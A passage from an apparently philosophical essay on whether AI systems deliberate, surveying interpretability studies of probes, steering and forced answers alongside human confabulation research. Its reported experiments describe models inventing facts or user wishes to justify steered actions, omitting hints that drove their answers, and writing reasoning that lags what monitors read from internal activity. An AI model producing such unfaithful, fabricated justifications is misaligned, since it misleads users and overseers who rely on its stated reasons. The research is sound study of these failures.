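and the port scores 6.0. If it gives them weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the beach scores 4.5 and the port 7.2. A program that has only the first set of weights will choose the beach. However long it runs, it will never arrive at the second set, because nothing in the formula bears on whether the weights are right.

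The programmer could make the program uncertain about the weights. If it gives each set a probability of one half, the beach averages 5.4 and the port 6.6, so it chooses the port. It could also ask Ines a question before booking, much as the navigation program checks the traffic. Some machine-learning systems similarly learn what people value by observing or interacting with them.

This is a good method if there is already a fact about what Ines wants. Her boredom on the beach was evidence that there was one. But how much her sister ought to matter in how she spends her free time may not have been settled until she thought about it, in which case the program had nothing to discover before then. A programmer could let the program change its own weights, as Samuel did, but something has to determine which changes are improvements. In draughts, a change was an improvement if it helped the program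 win. For holidays, the program could use Ines's rating afterwards, but this assumes that a good holiday is one she later rates highly. She might reject that assumption if she had spent the ten days with a dying aunt.

A language model differs because nobody has written a preference function for holidays into it. If Ines asks it to plan a good holiday, it may ask whether she wants to rest. If she mentions the beach and the bus timetable, it may suggest that what she enjoyed was the company, and propose the port. A travel agent who did this would be deliberating in Wiggins's sense, so the objection to fixed preference functions does not show that the model is not deliberating.

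There are still reasons for caution. The model may fill in "good" with whatever people who write about holidays tend to like, and Ines may accept the suggestion because it sounds sensible. She will also find out in September whether she is bored, while the model will find out only if somebody tells it. And the model is helping to make her end precise, not one of its own. But lawyers and friends often help other people in this way, and nobody says that a lawyer fails to deliberate about a settlement because her client will have to live with it.

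### When neither option is better

Sometimes a person has worked out what she wants as far as she can and still finds neither option better. The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist. Each career is better in some respects, but neither seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra $500 a year for philosophers, would make that career better, but it doesn't seem to. Chang concludes that neither career is better than the other and that they aren't equal either, but "on a par".

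Utility functions have no room for this. For any two options *a* and *b*, exactly one of the following holds:

*U*(*a*) > *U*(*b*), *U*(*a*) < *U*(*b*) or *U*(*a*) = *U*(*b*).

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence*, Bryce Goodman argues that because machine-learning applications require a utility function, they cannot resolve choices between options that are on a par.

Not everyone accepts that there is a fourth relation. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* sets out rival explanations of why some choices are hard. A person choosing between careers may lack relevant information, so that one career is better but she doesn't know which. The word "better" may be vague and have borderline cases, like "bald". Or the values at stake may not be comparable at all. If ignorance is the right explanation, a program that handles uncertainty can represent hard choices well enough.

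Chang replies in *Human in the Loop!* that all of these explanations would make it permissible to toss a coin, as far as the options themselves are concerned. She thinks that tossing a coin between options on a par is never permissible in this sense. Choosing a career by coin toss does seem wrong, but a critic could say that people are uneasy about it because so much is at stake and they suspect they have missed something, which would fit the explanation from ignorance.

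Chang thinks that a person in this position can commit herself to one option and so create a reason for it. If the would-be trapeze artist has a secret love of sequins, she can make that her reason for joining the circus. By giving it a weight it did not have before, she partly makes herself into the kind of person she will be. Chang allows people to create reasons only when the reasons they already have do not settle the choice, so that they cannot turn just anything into a reason by an act of will.

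Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that this ability is a hallmark of agency and that current AI lacks it. They look at systems in which several neural networks, each trained separately, vote on a question such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. When the vote is tied, engineers have several ways to break it:

- choose the animal that was more common in the training data
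- average how confident the networks are
- find the most similar photograph among those already labelled
- follow the network with the lowest index number
- draw a random number.

None of these creates a reason. Swanepoel and Corks contrast them with a human manager who is choosing between two equally suitable job candidates and takes one's membership of a debating club as her reason for hiring that person.

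The photograph is a poor comparison because the animal either is or isn't a dog, and a tied vote means only that the networks failed to classify it. Someone who *willed* it to be a dog would be making a mistake. Swanepoel and Corks also describe the agent as having equal reasons for both options, whereas Chang's hard choices are between options that are *not* equal. Even the manager is an awkward example, since the candidate she turned down might think a coin toss would have been fairer than a reason she had made up.

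An agent built on a language model looks more like Chang's chooser. Suppose it has to pick one of two suppliers and writes that, from now on, it will favour local firms. The sentence is easy to write, but if the outer program saves it in the agent's notes, the agent may favour local firms next month as well. The sentence will then work as a plan does in Bratman's account of intention. But the agent seems to lose nothing if someone deletes the note, and it will carry on without the plan. The trapeze artist could also abandon the circus, but she would know that she was giving something up.

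A machine that resolved hard choices in Chang's way would have to be able to change its own objectives, and developers have good reasons not to allow that. Chang herself proposes only that machines recognise when options are on a par, so that a human can step in.

Deliberation probably doesn't require this ability either. Many people settle a hard choice by copying a friend or waiting for one of the offers to expire. They may have missed a chance to shape who they are, but they had still considered their options.

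### Ends that someone else supplied

A machine's basic goals seem to come from its makers, whether or not it can create reasons. Rehak (2025) argues on this ground in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems are tools and have no agency. People outside the system set its goals and "intentions", even when engineers call it autonomous. Any variation in its output comes from random parameters that developers built in, and they modify the system if it fails to serve their purposes.

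People sometimes say that a computer decided something when a person did. In an example of Moor's, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff. Somebody in the company made that decision, and the computer only worked out which 20% of the staff had been there for the shortest time.

But people do not choose their basic ends from nothing either. Evolution gave them a taste for sugar and a fear of heights, and a child who grows up among musicians may want to play the violin before she can say why. Dennett makes a similar comparison in his story of a robot built to preserve its sleeping owner. If an end had to come from no one and nothing else to be a person's own, nobody would have any ends of their own. More plausibly, an end becomes a person's own through what she does with it later. The young violinist may come to love playing, or she may realize at fifteen that she was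 only pleasing her father and give it up.

Upbringing and engineering differ in how much control remains afterwards rather than in the origin of the goals. Parents have plans for their children, just as developers do for their systems, but parents cannot directly change what a child wants, and evolution does not revise anyone's desires during their lifetime. Developers can retrain a system whenever they dislike its goals. Suppose an employer could similarly change a worker's goals, sending her to a clinic for an adjustment each time she showed too much interest in a rival firm. We would hesitate to call her ambitions her own. Yet between visits she could compare job offers, consider what she would give up by accepting each, and change her mind. The clinic would take away some of her independence, but she could still deliberate.

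Another objection is that AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List accepts that this is true of many, but compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Such a system would act on its own initiative, although someone else would still have set its overall task.

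Sloman denied that every motive has to serve some reward or larger goal. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he suggested that evolution has given animals mechanisms that simply produce motives in certain circumstances. A young animal may chase a rolling object without expecting anything from it. Chasing may make it a better hunter later, which would explain why the mechanism evolved, but the animal need not know or want this.

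An engineer could build such a mechanism into a machine. Suppose that whenever the delivery robot passes an unfamiliar object, part of its program creates the goal of seeing what is behind it. The robot would then have to weigh this goal, which its own architecture produced and nobody asked it to pursue, against its assigned task of delivering parcels. The designer built the mechanism but never gave the robot the particular goal of looking behind the new photocopier, just as evolution never gave anyone the particular wish to eat *this* cake.

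A motive of this kind gives the robot something to weigh against its instructions, which the refund agent seemed to lack. But it doesn't give the robot a way to judge whether the motive is worth having, so the robot might keep looking behind photocopiers for years.

### Whether anything has to matter to the machine

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland argued that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He held that a reader understands much of what people say and do only because she has a self to protect and a life that can go well or badly. For example, knowing what it is to be ashamed helps her see why a man in a story lies about losing his job.

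Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and contrasted it with judgment, which he described as deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He argued that a system that judges has to care whether its representations are true, and must defer to the world when they are not. He did not define judgment as exclusively human, but he thought existing systems were nowhere near capable of it.

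Some of what Haugeland and Smith ask for is behavior that testers can look for. Suppose the refund agent has to get a supplier's payment marked as received. An agent that aimed only for the mark would stop once it appeared. If the agent instead checked the bank account, found no money and reopened the case, it would be holding its records accountable to the world, in roughly Smith's sense. Such an agent will deliberate better because it will notice problems that nobody told it to look for.

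The harder part of the demand is that something must be at stake *for* the machine. Swanepoel and Corks draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that someone who cares about a thing makes herself vulnerable to losses and open to benefits, depending on what happens to it. A chess program can lose a game, but it is hard to say how losing would make it worse off. The delivery robot has to keep its battery charged, so things can go badly for it in that limited sense. For many people, though, the important question is whether the robot would mind. Swanepoel and Corks quote the philosopher Dieter Schönecker's remark that calling a computer's states feelings is like saying a planet flies because it moves through space.

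Minding seems to require consciousness, in the sense of having experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computers will have any, and argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. The connection with caring is clearest in his earlier book *Being You* (2021), where he traced emotions and moods to the brain's work of keeping the body alive. A living thing must maintain itself or die, so some outcomes are bad for it whatever anybody thinks of them. On this view, a computer that calculates which outcome is best has no such concern of its own.

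Experts disagree widely about whether machines can be conscious. Seth mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks conscious machines may be possible before long, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks they already exist. Seth accepts that today's AI systems are arguably intelligent, at least in some ways, and he does not claim that intelligence requires consciousness. Someone could therefore agree with his view of experience and still hold that such systems compare options and respond to what they find.

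List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free choice. An outside observer can look for goals, alternatives and control, whereas consciousness concerns what things are like for the system itself. He imagines a "philosophical zombie" that behaves exactly as a person does, with the same goals and control, but experiences nothing. He also imagines a passive "experience machine" that has experiences without choosing or controlling anything. List allows that choice and consciousness may occur together in humans and other complex animals. He also notes that some philosophers think nothing can have beliefs or goals without consciousness. If they are right, his zombie would have no goals and so could not choose.

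Moor offered the more ordinary example of a driver in heavy traffic, who can make many complicated decisions while thinking about something else and may not be aware of making them. This shows that a conscious being does not have to be conscious of each decision, but it leaves open whether something that was never conscious could make one. The example is also weakest for slow, attentive choices, which most deserve to be called deliberation, because someone deciding whether to leave her husband, for instance, generally knows that she is deciding.

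People can deliberate without a personal stake in the outcome. An executor dividing a dead stranger's furniture among relatives she has never met considers who used to sit in which chair and whether the piano would fit in the nephew's flat, though the outcome won't make her own life better or worse. Someone who thinks deliberation requires caring will answer that she cares about doing the job properly, and that otherwise she would have stopped at the first division the will allowed. That may be true of her. But if the role of caring is to keep her from stopping too soon, a machine could have something that plays the same role without feeling anything about the outcome.

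## Does a language model's written reasoning settle what it does?

Before the refund agent emails the supplier, it writes, "The part arrived a week late, so I should ask for a refund." If it was certain to send the email from the moment it received the task, its text alone can't settle whether it deliberated.

### What writing can do for a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each token by processing the request and everything it has written so far in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The chain of thought is therefore an input as well as an output. Once the agent has written that the supplier promised delivery by Friday, that sentence can influence every later token, including those that call the email tool.

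Writing also lets the model carry out more steps in a row. It can do only a limited number in one pass, but if it writes down an intermediate result, later passes can start from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps extend the range of problems such a network can solve. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that their proof concerns what is possible and leaves open whether a particular model uses its written steps this way.

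### Reading, pushing and interrupting a model

A probe reads a choice from a network's internal activity. At any point in the text, that activity is a long list of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Researchers find the probe's weights using cases where they know what the model went on to do, then test the probe on new cases. They usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random case of one kind higher than a random case of the other. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will call a tool. It gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three cases where the model does, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two where it doesn't. These make six pairs with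 one case of each kind. The probe scores the tool-calling case higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

As with the chess network, a probe shows only that the information is there, and steering can test whether the network uses it. Researchers average the internal activity over cases in which the model called a tool (μ₊) and over cases in which it did not (μ₋), and take the difference:

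*v* = μ₊ − μ₋.

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this to its activity *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. If these pushes change the model's choices more than equally large pushes in an unrelated direction do, activity along *v* plays some part in the choice.

Researchers can force a model to answer early with only control over the text. They stop the model partway through its reasoning, insert the end-of-reasoning marker and the first words of an answer, and let the model complete it. Repeating this after each sentence shows what the model would have answered at each point.

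### Whether to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice that agents make constantly, whether to call a tool or reply without one. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions. Each question gave the model a request and usually some tools, which were not always useful.

Before either of two models had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would call a tool. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on two tests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time, so something may have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

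Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. On one test, the strongest steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the cases where it otherwise would not have, and steering in the opposite direction stopped 49% of its calls. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, judging statements true or false, flipped no choices.

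The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so these flips do not show that it had chosen beforehand. The steering was also more effective when Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing. With reasoning switched off, the 62% fell to 29% and the 49% to 18%. Perhaps each steered sentence influenced the next, and the text gradually built a case for the new choice. But a longer text also gives the steering more chances to work, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

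Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answers and got an even more one-sided result for tool choice. When Qwen3-4B had to pick one tool from a list, it named the same tool at every point in its reasoning in about 98% of cases. Many such choices need little thought, as when a user asks about the weather in Quintana Roo and one of the tools looks up the weather.

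### Reasons for a choice that somebody else caused

In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the playback volume. Without steering, the model wrote that this tool could not play music, and told the user so. When the researchers steered it towards calling a tool, it began in almost the same words and again noted that the request was about music rather than volume. But it then wrote that the user might want the song and that the available function was the volume control, "so the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

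The model could also produce reasons for not acting. Another user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the model normally used its tool for finding one straight away. When the researchers pushed it away from calling tools, it wrote nearly three times as much, wavered over whether the tool needed the name of the state, and then asked the user for more details.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how steering changed the responses. On one test, the two agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. They classed 53 as invented support, such as made-up facts or wishes the user had not expressed. In the other five, Qwen3-4B mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

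Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, got similar results from five small models that answered yes-or-no questions. When they steered one model towards "yes" on a question about sport, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other cases a model stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The comparison was less clear than the one for tools, because large pushes in random directions also flipped many answers, apparently by damaging the model's general reasoning. Pushes along the probe's direction still flipped more, especially in the two largest models.

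The text may still have played a part in these choices, because the steering affected the text too. The steering may have led Qwen3-4B to write that setting the volume was the correct action, and writing this may have led it to set the volume. Similarly, someone who has been drugged without knowing it can reason badly and then act on that reasoning. The examples do show that a model can produce fluent reasons for a choice without ever mentioning its main cause.

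An ordinary hint in a question can have the same effect as steering. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models with four to eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a ready-made earlier answer from the model itself, or a tag marking one option as correct. If a model switched to the hinted option, they called its reasoning motivated. They focused on cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint.

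Before the model had written anything, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 which responses would be motivated. This is much better than guessing but well below the figures for calling a tool, so a model's starting state only partly determined whether it would follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how well a probe could identify the hinted option during the reasoning. In one example, where Qwen-3-8B received an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the guessing rate of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have drawn on the hint again as it approached its answer.

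This experiment gives stronger grounds for distrusting the text than a probe alone could, because the researchers asked the same question with and without the hint. When the answer changed, the hint was very probably the reason, but the text didn't mention it. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite earlier findings that more capable models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also often fail to mention misleading hints. The models in this experiment followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue for several answers.

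### Answers that the model works out as it writes

Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B write solutions to 200 school arithmetic word problems, and forced an answer after each step. He found almost no sign of early answers.

| Where the model had to answer | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| After step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| After step 2 | 14% | 8% |
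| After step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| After step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| After the full reasoning | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the 3B model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer only 4.1%. If a problem requires adding two prices, subtracting a discount and dividing by the number of friends, the answer is not available until the model has done most of these steps.

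Datta and colleagues' best-known result seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it is an average over four kinds of task and depends heavily on their mix. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Forced answer changed at least once | Not counting brief changes |
|---|---|---|
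| Choose a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Write a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Give a number | 80.6% | 76.5% |

Models seemed to work out their answers as they wrote on most numerical problems but on hardly any tool choices, so testing only one of these tasks would have been misleading about models in general. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and about 60 on numerical problems.

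Cox and colleagues found the same pattern among their yes-or-no questions. Before the reasoning began, their probes could predict, with an AUROC of at least 0.988, whether a model would call a historical statement anachronistic. Written reasoning made little difference to most models' accuracy on that task. For logical deduction, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88, and written reasoning often improved accuracy a great deal, in Gemma 2 9B's case from 65% to 90%.

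In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared probes and forced answers with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one. On a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning progressed.

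Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model's internal activity did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the hard science questions.

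Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were working something out although its internal activity already strongly indicates an answer. That word may suggest more than the evidence supports. Someone who thinks the answer is probably B may still go through C and D without mentioning her hunch, and she isn't pretending to reason. Boppana and colleagues also found that when a model wrote that it had made a mistake or suddenly realised something, it almost always did so in a response where the probe's reading of its internal activity also shifted a lot. The results were mixed on whether the two happened at the same moment.

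Text that comes after the last change of answer can also be useful. A diner who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has not changed her answer, but the second sum would have caught a mistake. Such checking seems to have achieved little for the small models studied by Datta and colleagues, who trained a probe to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping the reasoning at that point saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

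### Whether to speak or stay silent

In arithmetic, the model must calculate the correct answer, so it is unsurprising that the answer appears late. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that a model also decided late in a case closer to everyday deliberation. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it decide whether to stay silent or join in, for example to correct a wrong deadline.

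Before the reasoning began, a probe of the model's internal activity could predict the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the internal activity added little to what the words already revealed. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it reached 0.976 at the end.

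The last figure may be less impressive than it looks, because by that point the model has often written something like "so I should stay silent", and a probe can pick this up from the activity those words produce. The low earlier figures are better evidence, and they don't seem to result from a weak method. Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide without writing any reasoning, and a probe could read that version's decision from the start with an AUROC of 0.997. However, the late rise is based on only 196 cases, most of them short reconstructed exchanges. In full conversations, the model's activity contained a modest early sign of the decision.

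Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could predict why the conversation might need a contribution. Its accuracy was about 51% across five possible reasons, such as a factual error or an undefined term. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 34%, close to the 29% reached by probes trained on shuffled labels. The model seems to have registered what kind of situation it was in first and settled what to do about it later, which is roughly the order one would expect if it was deliberating.

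The comparison with a words-only classifier also matters for the results on tools. Anyone who sees a question about the weather and a weather tool can predict that the model will use the tool. A high AUROC before the reasoning may therefore partly reflect how obvious the choice is from the request, rather than a commitment the model has already made.

### Removing the text and replacing it

To test whether the written reasoning matters, Cox and colleagues replaced it with a row of dots in cases where a model had answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, this changed no more than a fifth of the answers. They also replaced it with mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, this changed more than half of the answers in every model, although writing out their reasoning had helped the models least on these questions.

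These two results are compatible. A model may follow its written reasoning when someone tampers with it, even if it doesn't need that reasoning to reach an answer, just as a driver who knows the way home might still follow her navigation app down the wrong road.

In driving, replacing the text can have a very large effect. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines models that use camera images to control cars or robots. Some of these models write their reasoning before they choose an action. Substituting incorrect reasoning while leaving the images unchanged lowered one model's navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. The text can therefore determine the action, at least when it comes first. But this does not show that the model's own text usually makes a difference, since that text may mostly recommend what the model would have done anyway.

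Lin and colleagues then trained models to choose the action first and write the explanation afterwards. These models did better than both models that reasoned first and models that wrote no reasoning. Reasoning before acting helped weaker models, but it made no difference to stronger ones or made them worse. Part of the act-first models' advantage may come from their training rather than from the order, because they and the reason-first models learned to predict actions from different information. But if the best of these systems choose an action before they write anything, their written reasoning cannot settle that action.

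Replacing only part of the text can be misleading too. Garcia changed only the last line of correct solutions to arithmetic problems, so that it stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B then gave that wrong answer every time, and the 3B model did so in 63% of cases. These models had reasoned step by step when they wrote their own solutions, yet they ignored the correct steps when they read a finished one. In a test where the wrong last line misled the 7B model 59% of the time, moving the wrong answer to a heading before the question reduced this to 2%. An experimenter who corrupted the ends of such solutions might conclude that the last steps matter most to the reasoning, when the models were mainly copying a number.

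Cutting reasoning short causes a similar problem in the conversation experiment. When Qwen3-8B decided without reasoning, it spoke up at about 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. Stopping the reasoning halfway changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model back towards always speaking. To account for this, Mendi and Bent compared the first half of the model's own reasoning with the filler. The real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with its full reasoning, an effect they describe as modest but statistically reliable.

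### A leaning is not yet a decision

List leans towards ordering juice, so his friends can predict his order, but he can still choose something else if the waiter says there is none. An intention to order juice, by contrast, would limit which options he went on considering. A probe that predicts a model's choice before the model writes might be detecting either a leaning like this or something more like an intention, and we can't determine which from a higher AUROC.

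On the anachronism questions, the probes could predict each model's answer almost perfectly before it wrote anything, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers. An answer that was predictable in advance could therefore still be changed by the reasoning that followed. Tool choices could also be influenced during the writing, though in that case by steering.

A model that settles a choice before it starts writing may still have compared the options. By the time it writes its first word, the request has passed through all of its layers. Researchers have found signs that a chess network works out future moves in a single pass, without writing anything, so a language model might compare two tools in the same way. It might also just react to a familiar kind of request. The experiments on timing can't distinguish these possibilities.

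Steering a model towards calling a tool does not distinguish them either, because it is more like overwriting a move in a table of noughts-and-crosses moves than changing the predicted result of a move. A version of Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test would be more informative. Researchers could alter whatever represents the fact that the volume tool cannot play music, and see whether the model then called the tool to play "Baby Shark".

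### Larger models and longer problems

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Probing and steering require access to a network's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. The largest models in these studies, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, are open models from 2025.

A model's size seems to matter, but not in a single direction. Boppana and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on the same recall questions. In the largest, a probe could read the answer early in the reasoning. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so more of what it writes about easy questions may be unnecessary. The larger model was also harder to mislead in Garcia's experiment,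 where a wrong last line decided the answer in 30% of cases for a model with 14 billion parameters and 1% for one with 32 billion.

Some evidence about closed models comes from their behaviour. Mendi and Bent found that GPT-5.1, when deciding directly, spoke up at 47% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and that asking it to reason first raised this to 73%. GPT-4o hardly changed. Asking GPT-5.1 to reason therefore changed what it did, though the figures do not show whether the content of its reasoning was responsible. Anthropic's researchers can examine the internal workings of their own models, and Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude planned rhyming words before it completed a line of verse, though it still had to find the rest of the line.

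The same is true, on a much larger scale, of long mathematical proofs, such as those AI systems produced in autumn 2026. A model might lean towards believing a conjecture from the start, as mathematicians often do, and a probe might detect this, but the leaning would not contain the proof. If the proof needs hundreds of steps that each use earlier results, the model has to keep those results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. It is therefore very unlikely that the model works out the whole proof before it starts writing.

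Datta and colleagues' results on harder tests partly support this. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer 73% of the time, and only 16% of its reasoning came after the last change. If brief changes are ignored, that share rises to 33%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, half or more of the reasoning came after the last change. But the model got only 5% of those questions right, so the answers that settled early were usually wrong.

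Length alone does not show that the *content* of the reasoning matters. Garcia mentions earlier work in which meaningless filler gave models room for hidden computation. A finished proof does not show how the model found it, because its steps support the conclusion equally well if the model wrote them up afterwards. A proof also concerns what is true rather than what to do.

But searching for a proof does involve choices about what to do. The model has to pick an approach, decide whether to continue when it gets stuck, and perhaps go back to an idea it had dropped. Suppose it writes that an induction argument fails at the second step, then switches to a geometric method. Researchers could change that sentence to say that the second step worked and see whether the model goes back to induction.

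## Do people deliberate in the way the comparison assumes?

When researchers steered a language model towards using a tool, the model wrote plausible reasons for using the tool and never mentioned the steering. That counts against the model only if people do better. Anyone who says that computers cannot consider choices "as people do" is assuming that people compare their options, know which features influenced them, and choose accordingly. Psychologists have found that people often don't do these things.

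### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly. The psychologists found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

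They also discuss an older experiment in which people solved a problem, which is closer to deliberation. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. When they ran out of ideas, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it so they could catch it while holding the other. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not, so the people who did mention the swinging cord may only have guessed correctly.

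Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually apply a general theory about what causes such choices, rather than remembering what happened in their minds. Their best evidence comes from comparing people exposed to a possible influence with people who weren't. They had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect. If the first group had been observing their own reactions, they should have judged the description's effect more accurately than the second group.

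On this theory, people give the right reason when the real cause is also the obvious one. For example, a woman who turns down an offer for her house because the buyer's loan might fall through will give that as her reason.

Nisbett and Wilson chose their cases expecting people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The shoppers also had no good reason to prefer any pair of stockings, so asking them for a reason invited them to make one up. But people make similar mistakes when much more is at stake. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people who heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too. They denied that the presence of others had affected them, however the experimenters put the question.

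Some critics think psychologists have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stocking study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper may know that she felt each pair and hesitated between the last two, and be unaware only of why the last pair seemed better. The article also argues that working out or remembering an explanation afterwards is not introspection. Earlier critics reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and a colleague and found that its participants did have some access to what had influenced them.

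The distinction is useful because people can consider the features of their options without knowing everything that made those features seem attractive. But if the shopper says she chose a pair for its finer knit, and all four pairs have the same knit, the knit still can't explain why she chose that pair over the others. If we apply the taking condition to choices, people will often fail its causal requirement while sincerely believing they have met it.

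### Defending the wrong photograph

In the stockings study, the effect of position shows only in the totals, since some people would have chosen the pair on the right anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. Sometimes he then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

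People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of the 354 completed swap trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was at most 26%. People with unlimited time noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and fairly dissimilar faces, they immediately detected no more than 27% of the swaps.

Some participants then praised features that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Three raters scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present this method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists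 had cited constantly but had not built a research programme on.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. It is less clear what the explanations show about the original choices. A participant might have chosen the blonde woman for her smile, forgotten which photograph they had pointed to, and then described the one in their hand. A few people holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled, so some of the original reason had survived. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about what causes the effect.

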